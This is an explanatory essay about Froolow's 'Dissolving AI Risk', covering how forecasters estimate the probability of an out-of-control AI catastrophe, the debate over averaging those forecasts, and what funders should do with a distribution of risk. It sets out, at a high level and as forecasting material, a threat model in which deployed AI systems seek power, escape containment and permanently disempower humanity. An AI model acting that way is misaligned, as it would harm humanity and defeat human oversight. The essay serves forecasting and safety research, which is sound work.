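# Froolow on how effective altruists should state and act on estimates of AI catastrophe

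## The essay and the result behind the recommendations

Froolow is the forum name of Alex Bates, a health economist who published *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in the autumn of 2022. The essay is about how to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort will do the most good. Many of them count advanced AI among the largest threats to humanity's future. Froolow looked at one such threat, an out-of-control AI catastrophe, in which an AI that nobody controls permanently disempowers humanity. Forecasters had usually given its probability as a single number, called a point estimate. Froolow wanted them to report a distribution of risk, which shows a range of possible risk levels and the share of cases at each. The distribution built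 from forecasters' own answers put slightly more than half its weight on risks below 3% and a small part on risks that would frighten almost anyone.

Froolow built cost-effectiveness models for a large pharmaceutical company and came to effective altruism from outside, through a contest for criticism of the movement that Froolow heard about on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Froolow's entry, *Methods for improving uncertainty analysis in EA cost-effectiveness models* (2022), argued that effective altruists rarely checked systematically how far a model's answer would move if its inputs were wrong, as health economists routinely do. It used as its example the model that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses to compare charities. When Froolow varied the inputs over ranges that were admittedly guesses, every charity in the comparison had some chance of being the most cost-effective except GiveDirectly,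 which hands out cash.

That earlier essay also distinguished parameter uncertainty, which is not knowing the right numbers to put into a model, from structural uncertainty, which is not knowing which steps the model should have or how they should connect. The later essay, on AI, depends on this distinction. It is about parameter uncertainty, and Froolow left structure mostly for later work.

The contest judges liked the GiveWell essay but thought Froolow had not shown why uncertainty analysis matters in fields where people can measure very little. Forecasting AI catastrophe is such a field, and Froolow offered the new essay to show why the analysis matters there. The essay mainly argues for this kind of analysis, and Froolow claimed no new insight into AI.

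### The question the Future Fund asked

The occasion was another contest, in which the Future Fund, a grantmaker that belonged to the FTX Foundation, offered large prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead announced the contest in September 2022 and gave the fund's working probabilities. One of them concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described roughly as cheap AI systems able to replace human labour of all kinds. It was the probability that humanity goes extinct, or loses most of its future potential, because it loses control of the AGI, given that somebody develops AGI by 2070.

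Beckstead's answer was 15%. An entry that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. So an answer under 3% counted as a major change of view that would redirect a great deal of money. Beckstead described the probabilities as fair betting odds, at which the fund would be about equally willing to take either side of the bet.

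On 2 October, Froolow (2022) was still collecting material for an entry. *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates*, posted that day, noted that published forecasts mostly covered when AI will arrive and the overall chance that it ends badly. Few people had put numbers on the steps in between. The finished essay followed that autumn. FTX then filed for bankruptcy, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid. A different funder, Open Philanthropy, later gave the essay a third prize in its own contest. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists the essay under the name Alex Bates.

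### Six steps and 42 respondents

To analyse the uncertainty in a forecast one needs a forecast with visible parts. Froolow searched the forums for models that laid out the steps to catastrophe and put a probability on each, and found only one structure, along with ten reviews that filled the same structure with different numbers. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had broken the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on all the earlier ones:

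1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power would do for them (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
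5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, that is, it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith considered the numbers tentative, and by May 2022 had raised the total to more than 10%. The Carlsmith model is conjunctive, meaning that catastrophe requires every step to happen.

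Carlsmith's question differed slightly from the Future Fund's, so Froolow could not use Carlsmith's numbers unchanged. The fund's question assumes that AGI has been invented, which removes the first step. Froolow also added a step to separate an AI that escapes control from one that does terrible things because somebody told it to. Froolow then put the revised questions to readers of Astral Codex Ten, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Forty-two people answered, and 14 of them described themselves as full or marginal experts.

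| Step, each assuming the ones above it | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately sets the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
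| It scales up until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk when asked for directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The respondents were fairly consistent. When asked directly for the overall risk, they gave an average not far from the product of their average estimates for each step, and both figures are somewhat above Beckstead's 15%. The experts differed much from the whole group only on the fifth step, which concerns whether humanity could stop a misaligned AI that already has access to significant resources. Froolow calls this containment. The whole group gave it a little under a 50% chance, and the experts gave it about 25%.

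This is modest survey work. Froolow, who claimed no expertise in survey design, conceded that people read the word "alignment" in different ways and that respondents could not enter a range on the form. Froolow used the full group for the main result, reasoning that "expert" had no objective definition here and that the full group's answers were closer to the Future Fund's own.

### Why low answers count for more than high ones

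Froolow took the next step from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe has an enormous number of places where life could begin, yet we see no sign of anyone else. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) traced the puzzle to multiplying point estimates. In their toy example, the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If one uses the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and an empty one is almost impossible. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time.

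They then did something similar with scientists' published estimates of the factors in the Drake equation, the standard formula for the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. They picked one estimate of each factor at random, multiplied them together, and repeated this many times. The median result was 100 civilisations, but 30% of the results were below one.

Froolow applied this method, synthetic sampling, to the survey, calling it the SDO method after the three authors' initials. Each artificial forecast comes from multiplying six answers, one for each question, each taken from a respondent picked at random. Froolow generated 5,000 of these forecasts and treated each as a simulated world with its own level of risk. The method assumes that people's answers to different questions are independent of one another, which critics disputed.

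One might expect the high and low draws to cancel out. They do not, and a short multiplication shows why. Suppose that a typical answer to every question is 60%. Six such answers give 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%. Now suppose that the first four draws are typical and the fifth is a pessimist's idea of good news, 10%:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 ≈ 1.3%

After five steps the product is already well below what six typical answers would give. The last draw can't raise it, since even an answer of 100% would leave it at 1.3%. Because probabilities can't exceed 100%, a low answer can change the product far more than a high one. Replacing a 60% answer with 100% raises the product by two thirds, whereas replacing it with 10% divides the product by six, and replacing it with 1% divides it by sixty. Six draws give six chances of a low answer, and a single one is enough to make the product small.

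The effect depends on wide disagreement. To check this, Froolow varied each of Carlsmith's original probabilities by no more than 1% and sampled from those. The result was almost exactly Carlsmith's own point estimate, with no long tail of low risks.

### Three numbers from one survey

The essay contains three overall figures, and they are easy to confuse because two of them summarise the same 5,000 forecasts by different averages. The simple mean is the ordinary average: add the probabilities and divide by how many there are. The geometric mean of odds works on odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. For n forecasts one multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability:

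odds = p / (1 − p)

average odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

average probability = average odds / (1 + average odds)

The simple mean of three forecasts of 10%, 1% and 0.1% is 3.7%, and most of that comes from the 10%. Their geometric mean of odds is about 1.0%, because this average gives equal weight to each tenfold difference in odds. For the same reason, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.99% changes the geometric mean of odds much more than the simple mean.

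- **18.7%** is the product of the averaged steps. Froolow averaged the answers to each question first, by the geometric mean of odds, and then multiplied the six averages.
- **9.65%** is the simple mean of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts.
- **1.6%** is the geometric mean of odds of those same forecasts, and the figure that Froolow put at the head of the essay.

Froolow attributed the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to accounting for parameter uncertainty, which is only partly right. When the draws are independent, the simple mean of the products should equal the product of the simple means, with no sampling needed. Froolow later calculated that product as 9.74%. So the drop from 18.7% to a little under 10% comes from changing how the answers to each question are averaged. The rest comes from the type of average applied to the finished forecasts, and which type suits the purpose is disputed. The sampling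 itself contributes the spread of those forecasts.

Froolow asked readers not to dwell on the 1.6% and preferred to say that we more likely than not live in a low-risk world, meaning one where the chance of an out-of-control AI catastrophe is below 3%. About half of the simulated worlds are low-risk, and another 13% have a risk between 3% and 7%. High-risk worlds, where the risk is above 35%, make up 7.6%, and in about 5% of all the simulations the risk is 50% or more.

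These few high-risk worlds account for much of the simple mean. They must contribute more than 3 of its 9.65 percentage points, while the whole low-risk half can contribute at most about 1.5. Froolow recognized that this result has a pessimistic reading, since anyone who learned that we do not live in a low-risk world would have to conclude that the danger was a good deal worse than the average suggested.

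Froolow did not claim that the risk is negligible, but wrote that if a doctor put the chance of dying while donating bone marrow to a stranger at 1.6%, the decision would take very hard thought, and here all of humanity is at stake. The 1.6% summarises what a group of people interested in AI risk believe, so it is only as good as their judgement. It also covers only one kind of disaster, and excludes a government using an obedient AI to wage a genocidal war, or a pandemic that kills everyone because excessive caution held back the AI that could have found a cure.

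## Reporting a distribution instead of one number

Froolow wanted forecasters to publish the whole distribution of risk, and funders to rely less on any figure that summarises it. Put as an argument, the case in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* runs roughly like this:

1. Any average of a distribution discards information about its shape.
2. The discarded information can change what it is sensible to do.
3. It does so for AI risk, because a sensible policy for a low-risk world would be a poor one for a high-risk world.
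4. Therefore forecasters should publish the distribution, and funders should not act on an average alone.

The first premise is hardly in doubt. Some people who took Froolow's survey had a belief about a step with two peaks, but the form had room for only one number, so they had to choose one peak or enter a number between the two.

For the second premise, Froolow imagined a clothes shop owner who learns from a survey that humans have 1.97 legs on average, because some people have one leg or none. The owner orders every pair of trousers to fit 1.97 legs and sells none of them, because the average is accurate but no customer has that number of legs. Froolow also borrowed an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and makes ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising,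 because it would only mean that the coin landed tails.

### From legs to probabilities

One commenter on the essay accepted this for civilisations but not for probabilities. In the commenter's version, the coin decides whether humanity has a 3% or a 33% chance of extinction. Anyone who can't see how the coin landed should average the two, think extinction 18% likely and bet accordingly.

The two cases differ in how the payoff depends on the quantity being averaged. Trousers made for 1.97 legs sell for nothing, rather than for 98.5% of the price of a normal pair. A bet on an event, however, gains the same amount of value with each extra percentage point of probability. Someone who prices the bet at 18% overvalues it in the 3% world by as much as they undervalue it in the 33% world, so the errors cancel.

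Froolow gave the same commenter a better example than the trousers. An estate agent tells someone buying a house that homes in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that houses wired by an electrician named Smith have a 50% chance, and the rest about 1%. (This averages 10% if Smith wired about 18% of the houses.) An insurer who can't find out who wired which house can keep using 10%. But the owner of a particular house should replace the wiring or sell if Smith wired it, and can avoid paying for expensive insurance if he didn't. An owner who has heard only the 10% figure has no reason to find out whether Smith did the wiring.

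So the lesson of the trousers applies to decisions about probabilities when the options do well in some worlds and badly in others, but not to a plain bet. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, and had no connection with the contest, held nearly the same view. The commenter could not come up with a clear version of the trousers example that averages probabilities, but agreed that some decisions, such as whether to pay for information, need more than one number.

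### Whether a probability of a probability means anything

The commenter who changed Alexander's coin had a more general complaint, that probabilities of probabilities collapse into ordinary ones. Suppose someone gives 40% to the claim that Joe Biden has a 70% chance of re-election, and 60% to the claim that the chance is 45%. That person simply thinks re-election 55% likely:

0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.55

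The same sum shows that if Froolow's distribution is right, the headline figure of 1.6% cannot be the overall probability of catastrophe. The risk is above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated worlds. Even if the risk were zero everywhere else, those worlds would contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.66%, to the overall probability. The 13% of worlds with a risk between 3% and 7% add at least 0.4 percentage points, and the roughly 28% with a risk between 7% and 35% add at least about 2 more, which brings the minimum to about 5%.

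Another commenter defended such distributions, though not the 1.6%, arguing that a probability of a probability makes sense once one specifies what each probability is about. The outer probability might concern how hard it is to align an AI with human aims, and the inner one what people then do about it. Somebody could think there is a 50% chance that the problem is easy and the risk is 1%, and a 50% chance that it is hard and the risk is 99%. For betting purposes, this does reduce to a 50% risk. But the full distribution also suggests that extra effort would change little, because the outcome is nearly settled in either case. The first commenter then dropped the objection to stating probabilities of probabilities, but still objected to how Froolow had averaged them.

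Another critic asked whether AI risk has an underlying chance of this sort. A biased coin has one, but it is less clear that a house does, since what the owner learns about Smith may just be more evidence about whether the house will burn. This is a fair worry about the phrase "the risk in our world", but a distribution can be useful without settling it. Suppose two people both give 50% to heads on the next toss of a coin. One is sure the coin is fair, and the other treats every possible bias as equally likely. After three heads in a row, the first should still give 50% to heads on the next toss, and the second should give 80%. Someone could have predicted this difference from their distributions, but not from their original estimates, which were the same.

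To get this benefit, a forecaster must say what varies from world to world, and Froolow's distribution is weak on this point. A commenter compared two imaginary respondents. One is certain that humanity's survival depends on something like a fair coin toss in 2040. The other thinks that alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Both would answer 50% on a survey. A group of people like the first would therefore produce the same chart as a group like the second, although only the second group thinks that some possible worlds are very safe and others very dangerous.

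Froolow's simulated worlds differ in whose answers the computer drew. The chart therefore measures how much respondents disagree with one another, but not how unsure each of them is. Froolow deliberately didn't ask respondents for distributions, planning to generate the spread by sampling. A forecaster following Froolow's advice today would do better to ask each respondent for a distribution.

### Which average to bet with

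The Future Fund had asked for betting odds, so the choice of average mattered a great deal. Froolow's simple mean, 9.65%, lies within the range that Beckstead did not count as a major change of view, while the geometric mean of odds, 1.6%, meets the threshold for the largest prize.

The commenter from the FTX Foundation argued for the simple mean, and missed with the first example. A fair coin decides whether a second coin has a 99% or a 1% chance of landing heads. Overall the chance of heads is plainly 50%. The commenter took the geometric mean of the two probabilities and got a little under 10% for heads, and would have got the same for tails, although the two must add up to 100%. But Froolow had averaged odds, and the geometric mean of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 is even odds, which is the right answer. (The essay's main text had said only "geometric mean", and Froolow corrected it.)

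The second example is lopsided, and it works. You toss two coins and win only if both land heads. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you don't know which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. You may press a button that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose.

By the simple mean, the chance of winning is 25%, and pressing is worth

0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = +$5

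By the geometric mean of odds, the two chances become odds of 0.0101 and 0.9608, and

√(0.0101 × 0.9608) ≈ 0.0985

which is a probability of about 9%. (The commenter gave 9.85%, which is the odds figure.) At 9% the button appears to lose about $11, so you would refuse.

Refusing the bet is a mistake. If 1,000 people took it, half of them with each version of coin B, about 5 people in the unlucky half would win and about 245 in the lucky half. The 250 winners would collect $20,000 in total and the 750 losers would pay $15,000 in total, so the group would gain $5,000, or $5 per person.

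Froolow had suggested in a footnote that the geometric mean might give fair odds under a different sort of bet, one that penalises forecasters for being overconfident or underconfident. The usual penalty is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the coin game, the simple mean of 25% again does better, with an expected penalty of 0.1875 compared with about 0.213 for the geometric mean of 9%. Froolow withdrew the footnote after a commenter queried it.

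The same commenter noticed that independent sampling doesn't change the simple mean, which matters more for the essay's argument. Suppose a survey has two questions, and one respondent answers 20% to both while the other answers 80% to both. The average answer to each question is 50%, and the product of the averages is 25%. Mixing the respondents' answers gives four equally likely forecasts: 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%. Three of these are below 25%, and the geometric mean of odds for all four is about 18.5%, but their simple mean is still 25%.

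At the commenter's request, Froolow multiplied the simple means from the real survey, which gave the 9.74%. Froolow attributed the small difference from 9.65% to missing answers. So sampling by itself does not lower the probability at which one should bet, but it does show how the risk might be spread around that probability.

One proponent of the geometric mean of odds, quoted by a commenter, recommended it as the default for pooling the considered opinions of several forecasters, and knew of two large comparisons in which it had done better than both the simple mean and the median. The same person advised using the simple mean for models whose assumptions exclude one another. Froolow saw that the dispute depended on whether the simulated results were still like forecasts or had become more like outcomes. They look much more like outcomes, since Froolow calls them worlds, only one of which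 can be ours, and wants funders to plan for them separately. This favours the simple mean.

A later post on the same forum gave a good reason to be uneasy about the simple mean too. In the post, a journalist presses a cosmologist for the chance that we live in a simulation and somebody shuts it down. The cosmologist, who has no idea, gives 1% to each tenfold band of probability from one in 10¹⁰⁰ up to certainty. The median is one in 10⁵⁰. The simple mean is about 1 in 230, and nine tenths of it comes from the top band. If the cosmologist believes that the top band deserves 1%, then 1 in 230 is the right betting figure. But that 1% is doubtful, because the cosmologist wrote it down only to express ignorance, and a reader who saw only "1 in 230" would not know to question it. This is perhaps a better argument for publishing distributions than the trousers example.

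Froolow eventually conceded most of the dispute over averages and was "not sure there is a principled reason" for preferring either one. Froolow still weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds but defended the essay for its distribution rather than for that choice, and said that an argument resting on a new way of averaging would be "mathematical sophistry".

Earlier in the exchange, Froolow had complained that the Future Fund put too much emphasis on summary figures. The commenter from the FTX Foundation replied that the fund already reasoned with distributions when it estimated costs and benefits. If so, the fund had little to learn from Froolow about method, and its probabilities already allowed for the uncertainty. The only public evidence was a hint that one of the fund's staff had been discussing improvements to Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with distributions.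 Outsiders could not check the claim because the fund had published only point estimates, and the commenter agreed that it was reasonable to criticise the fund for that.

### How forecasters state the risk now

Public statements of AI risk in 2026 still often consist of one figure. In September Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". CBS News (2026) used the figure in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The figure is only a lower bound, so Hubinger's estimate could be 11% or 60%, and readers can't tell how confident he is in it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the statement to object that such numbers have no data behind them, but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030 instead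 of the next decade. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, was also critical, and suggested that people who find the many considerations too vexing to hold in mind just make up a number.

Other sources describe the spread of opinion in words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, discusses AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. It cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of such scenarios vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Readers learn from this that experts disagree, but not where most of their estimates lie or how far the extremes reach.

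Several forecasters publish full distributions for when advanced AI will arrive. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paradox paper that Froolow drew on, collects examples in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). One is by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at nearly all mental work, but gives only a 27% chance that this happens by then. The median is 2030, with a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ord argues that people who hear "four years" will take it to mean three to five, and that when a named year passes without advanced AI, they will stop trusting whoever named it.

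Ord also makes Froolow's point about decisions. In Kokotajlo's distribution, the next US presidential term is the most likely time for transformative AI to arrive, at 35%. Someone who planned only for that term would be unprepared for the other 65%. But a date is a quantity, like a number of legs, and a distribution of dates does not reduce to a single date. Ord's argument therefore strongly supports publishing distributions of dates, but it applies to distributions of risk only for decisions like the house owner's.

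Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) raise a more basic doubt about the numbers themselves in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They were not responding to Froolow, but their objection applies to any forecast of this kind, whether it is given as one figure or many. They wrote that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence, and that forecasts of AI catastrophe deserve the same treatment. One reply on the Effective Altruism Forum was that a critic who calls the risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, but with a word that readers will interpret differently.

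The reply is sound, but it gives no evidence for any particular number, and neither does sampling from 42 people's guesses. Even so, a policymaker who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion would learn more from Froolow's distribution than from the 1.6%, because its results range from well below 1% to above 50%, which shows how little those guesses settle.

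## Funding for low-risk and high-risk worlds

Froolow did not expect the new distribution to change much for most people who worry about AI, for three reasons. First, forecasters already admitted that their estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Beckstead's 15% is a little over nine times Froolow's 1.6%, so anyone who accepted that much imprecision before can still accept it. Second, health economists ask how much good each dollar does, and Froolow thought that a lot of cheap, useful safety work had no funding and would be worth paying for whether the risk was 1%, 10% or 100%. Third, the figures cover only one kind of AI disaster, and Froolow wanted to see similar analyses of the others before anyone revised their beliefs radically.

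The second reason holds only if the project still beats the next use of the money when the risk is low. A project that removes a hundredth of the risk does ten times as much good when the risk is 10% as when it is 1%. If the project is fifty times better than the next use of the money at a risk of 10%, it is still five times better at 1%, and Froolow is right. If it is only three times better at 10%, then at 1% the money should go elsewhere. Effective altruists weigh AI against causes such as malaria, so some will face this choice.

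### Two plans, and a way to choose between them

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Froolow advised funders to stop preparing for a middling risk and to prepare at least two strategies instead. In a high-risk world, humanity might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid losing control of it. In a low-risk world, we might treat AI the way we treat natural pandemics, mostly trusting countries not to take stupid risks and then committing enormous resources if something breaks out.

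It is not obvious which of the two strategies suits the roughly 41% of Froolow's simulated worlds where the risk is between 3% and 35%. There are more than five times as many of these worlds as high-risk ones. The pandemic plan assumes that people can still stop an AI after the trouble has started. That is reasonable if the risk is low because containment is easy. But if the risk is low for another reason, such as alignment being easy, a massive late response might achieve nothing in the rare case where we needed it.

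Funders need to know which sort of world we are in to choose between the plans, and Froolow wanted them to spend much more on finding out by studying individual steps in the Carlsmith model. For each step, Froolow compared the answers the computer had drawn in low-risk worlds with those in high-risk worlds. The answers on incentives to build AGI were nearly the same in both, so learning more about incentives would help little. Two steps separated the worlds best: whether somebody deliberately tells an AI to end humanity, and whether an escaped AI would grow until it had disempowered nearly everyone. Froolow set the first aside because an AI that follows such an order kills most of us anyway, which left the second step, containment.

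Froolow is inconsistent about the best early sign of which world we are in. It is containment in the summary but the ease of alignment in the conclusion. The comparison of steps supports the summary, so the conclusion looks like a slip. The choice of alignment is understandable, because Froolow noticed that if the chance that alignment is hard were 20% or less, a high-risk world would be very unlikely. In fact it would be impossible, since the six probabilities would then multiply to 20% at most. But a probability that low at any other step would also rule it out, so this is no special reason to study alignment.

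Froolow also wrote that if humanity has a 60% chance or better of containing a hostile AI, we very probably live in a safe world. This goes too far. A 60% chance of containment leaves a 40% chance that the AI takes over. With the whole group's average answers for the other five steps, the overall risk is

0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.40 × 0.872 ≈ 13%

which is close to Beckstead's original figure and well above 3%. Good news about containment would make a high-risk world very unlikely, because the other five steps would have to multiply to more than 87.5%. But it would not be enough to justify the relaxed plan. Froolow had compared only the two extremes, and the evidence that rules out one extreme does not put us at the other.

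Froolow also thought outreach should focus on containment. Froolow suggested that people who are not worried about AI think of it rather like virus research, where somebody will do something stupid and start a pandemic, and then somebody else will invent a vaccine. Froolow argued that there is little point in persuading these people that alignment is hard, because they already accept it. Advocates should instead try to convince them that our chance of containing the AI is one in four, as the self-described experts thought, and not one in two.

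This one step explains a little over half of the difference between the experts' overall estimate and the whole group's, though Froolow attributed almost all of the difference to it. Replacing only the whole group's containment figure with the experts' raises the group's product from 18.7% to about 25%, compared with 29.6% for the experts. The rest comes from small differences on other steps, which compound.

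The outreach advice is also hard to reconcile with the research advice. If containment is the main unknown that funders should pay to investigate, they should not also pay to persuade the public of the answer that 14 self-described experts gave. Froolow even suspected a selection effect among those experts, since people who find AI alarming are more likely to study it.

### What it is worth to find out

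Economists use the term "value of information" for the benefit of learning something before making a decision. Froolow's faulty-wiring example illustrates this. If the yearly chance of fire is 50% in houses Smith wired, 1% in the others and 10% on average, the chance that Smith wired a particular house is about 18.4%.

Froolow gave no costs, so these are invented for illustration. Suppose a fire costs the owner 100, and rewiring the house costs 15 and cuts the risk to 1%. The expected costs over one year are as follows.

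| What the owner knows | Leave the wiring | Rewire |
|---|---|---|
| Smith did the wiring | 50 | 16 |
| Somebody else did | 1 | 16 |
| Nothing about who did it | 10 | 16 |

An owner who knows nothing should leave the wiring alone and accept an expected cost of 10. An owner who can find out first will rewire if it was Smith and otherwise do nothing, so the expected cost is

0.184 × 16 + 0.816 × 1 ≈ 3.8

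The owner should therefore pay up to about 6.2 to learn the fact. But information has value only if it might change what somebody does. Suppose rewiring cost 60. Even the owner of a Smith house would then do better to risk the fire, at an expected cost of 50, than to rewire, at an expected cost of 61. The fact would be worth nothing, because nobody would rewire whatever they learned, although it would still move the owner's estimate from 10% to 50% or 1%.

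If a smoke alarm is cheap enough to be worth fitting in every house, the owner can fit one without asking about Smith. Froolow's advice to individuals fits with the advice to funders in the same way. We don't need to know which kind of world we live in to fund safety work that is cheap enough to be worthwhile in both. That knowledge matters only for expensive measures that make sense in one kind of world but not the other.

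Froolow estimated that information about AI could be worth trillions of dollars because it could spare us the cost of protective infrastructure that a low-risk world would not need. This is the right way to count its value if we would otherwise build the infrastructure. But Froolow had just complained that even cheap and effective work lacked money, which suggests that we would build very little without more information. In the house example, the uninformed owner does nothing, so the whole benefit of information comes from the Smith houses, where the owner learns to act. The larger benefit for AI may likewise be an early warning that we live in a high-risk world. The research could still be worth a great deal, but the savings Froolow counted don't measure its value.

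We also have no one who can tell us the answer, as the builder could. Suppose the builder is right about who wired a house only 80% of the time. With the original costs, the owner should still rewire if the builder names Smith and otherwise leave the house alone. But the builder will sometimes name Smith wrongly and sometimes miss a house that Smith wired, so his opinion is worth only about 2.5 instead of 6.2. Research on containment would also be unreliable, probably more so than the builder.

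### Which part of the risk a funder can change

The strongest objection to the funding advice came from the commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation. The commenter thought that expanding a single probability into a spread adds nothing by itself, because one can do it in any number of ways. Imagine someone drawing a ball from an urn, with a 10% chance that the ball is dangerous. The same 10% could arise in two stages, in which chance first picks the urn and then the ball:

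- Half the time the urn has a 9.9% risk, and half the time 10.1%.
- Half the time the urn has a 1% risk, and half the time 19%.
- Nine times in ten the urn has a 0.1% risk, and one time in ten 99.1%.

If we can affect only the second draw, safety work would achieve least in the last case, because the outcome is nearly settled once we have our urn. If we could affect the first draw, the last case would be the most promising. Halving the chance of getting the worse urn would cut the total risk from 10% to about 5%. In the first case it would cut the risk only to 9.95%, because the urns hardly differ.

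Before a spread of probabilities can guide action, someone has to say which part of it our efforts could change. The commenter's rule was to spread the probability only over things that an intervention will not affect, work out what the intervention does in each case, and then combine the results. Froolow's survey does not make this separation. Suppose, in the commenter's deliberately extreme example, that a quarter of respondents put the chance that alignment is hard near zero and the rest put it near 100%. They could be disagreeing about a fact of nature that is already settled, in which case little that we do about alignment will matter. The same answers could also arise because the quarter expect that only rich companies with alignment teams will be able to build AGI, while the rest expect that anyone will. In that case, a funder could do a lot of good by helping to keep AGI in the hands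 of developers with such teams.

The two imaginary respondents who both answer 50% raise a similar problem. The one who thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy or very hard should want to fund research into which it is, since the result would move the estimate to about 1% or 99%. The other expects something like a coin toss in 2040, so research before then would be worth nothing because it could not reveal the outcome. Froolow's advice to spend more on such research is therefore good only if most forecasters are unsure how hard alignment is, and the chart cannot show whether they are.

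Froolow accepted much of this. In the exchange that produced the house example, Froolow wrote that doing anything with the distribution "requires a totally different model" and that the essay was not about what to do. This is a large concession, because Froolow had given funders a list of things to do. It doesn't undermine the idea of preparing for more than one world, but a funder who wants to know how much to spend on each plan will have to build that different model.

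### How the funders responded

The Future Fund closed before it could respond. Open Philanthropy's $25,000 prize was one of two third prizes in a contest with 135 entries. Schukraft cautioned in the announcement that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, that they sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. Asked in the comments how far the contest had changed the funder's mind, Schukraft replied that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, since the contest had asked for challenges to the judges' views.

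Other readers thought the prize was a mistake. Zach Stein-Perlman called the essay "methodologically doomed" and worried that people would defer to a prestigious funder's taste and put it on reading lists. Stein-Perlman admitted to having read little of it, but more careful readers shared the complaint about its headline average. Ted Sanders, another entrant, at first suspected a sleight of hand, then reread the essay and withdrew part of the criticism. Sanders thought it a shame that the original discussion had focused so much on averages, because the essay had much more to debate. Its recommendations to funders were among the parts that got less attention.

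Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, explained its early interest in AI safety in the Semafor interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* by saying, "It’s a low probability, but a really big outcome". This argument from one probability and very high stakes is closer to what Froolow told individuals than to what Froolow told funders.

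More recent statements are about timing. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of those programmes said the funder was giving more money, and faster, because transformative AI may arrive soon. The funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. Its staff expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from their main funding partner in 2026, according to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, though the two totals may not cover the same kinds of work. As staff came to expect transformative AI sooner, they also put more effort into filling gaps for which they had received no good applications.

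Worldview diversification may be the funder's general principle closest to Froolow's two plans. It means dividing money among several outlooks instead of putting it all behind the most likely one. Klemin, who writes the funder's newsletter, announced a new explainer on the idea in late 2025. But the principle concerns broad views about what matters and how the world works, so a funder could follow it and still use a single figure for AI risk.

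### Questions that would move a forecast

Open Philanthropy did fund the kind of research Froolow wanted. In December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make useful predictions about hard questions. The institute's scientists had started one relevant project in May 2022, before Froolow's essay appeared. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the events that would most change people's estimates of AI risk.

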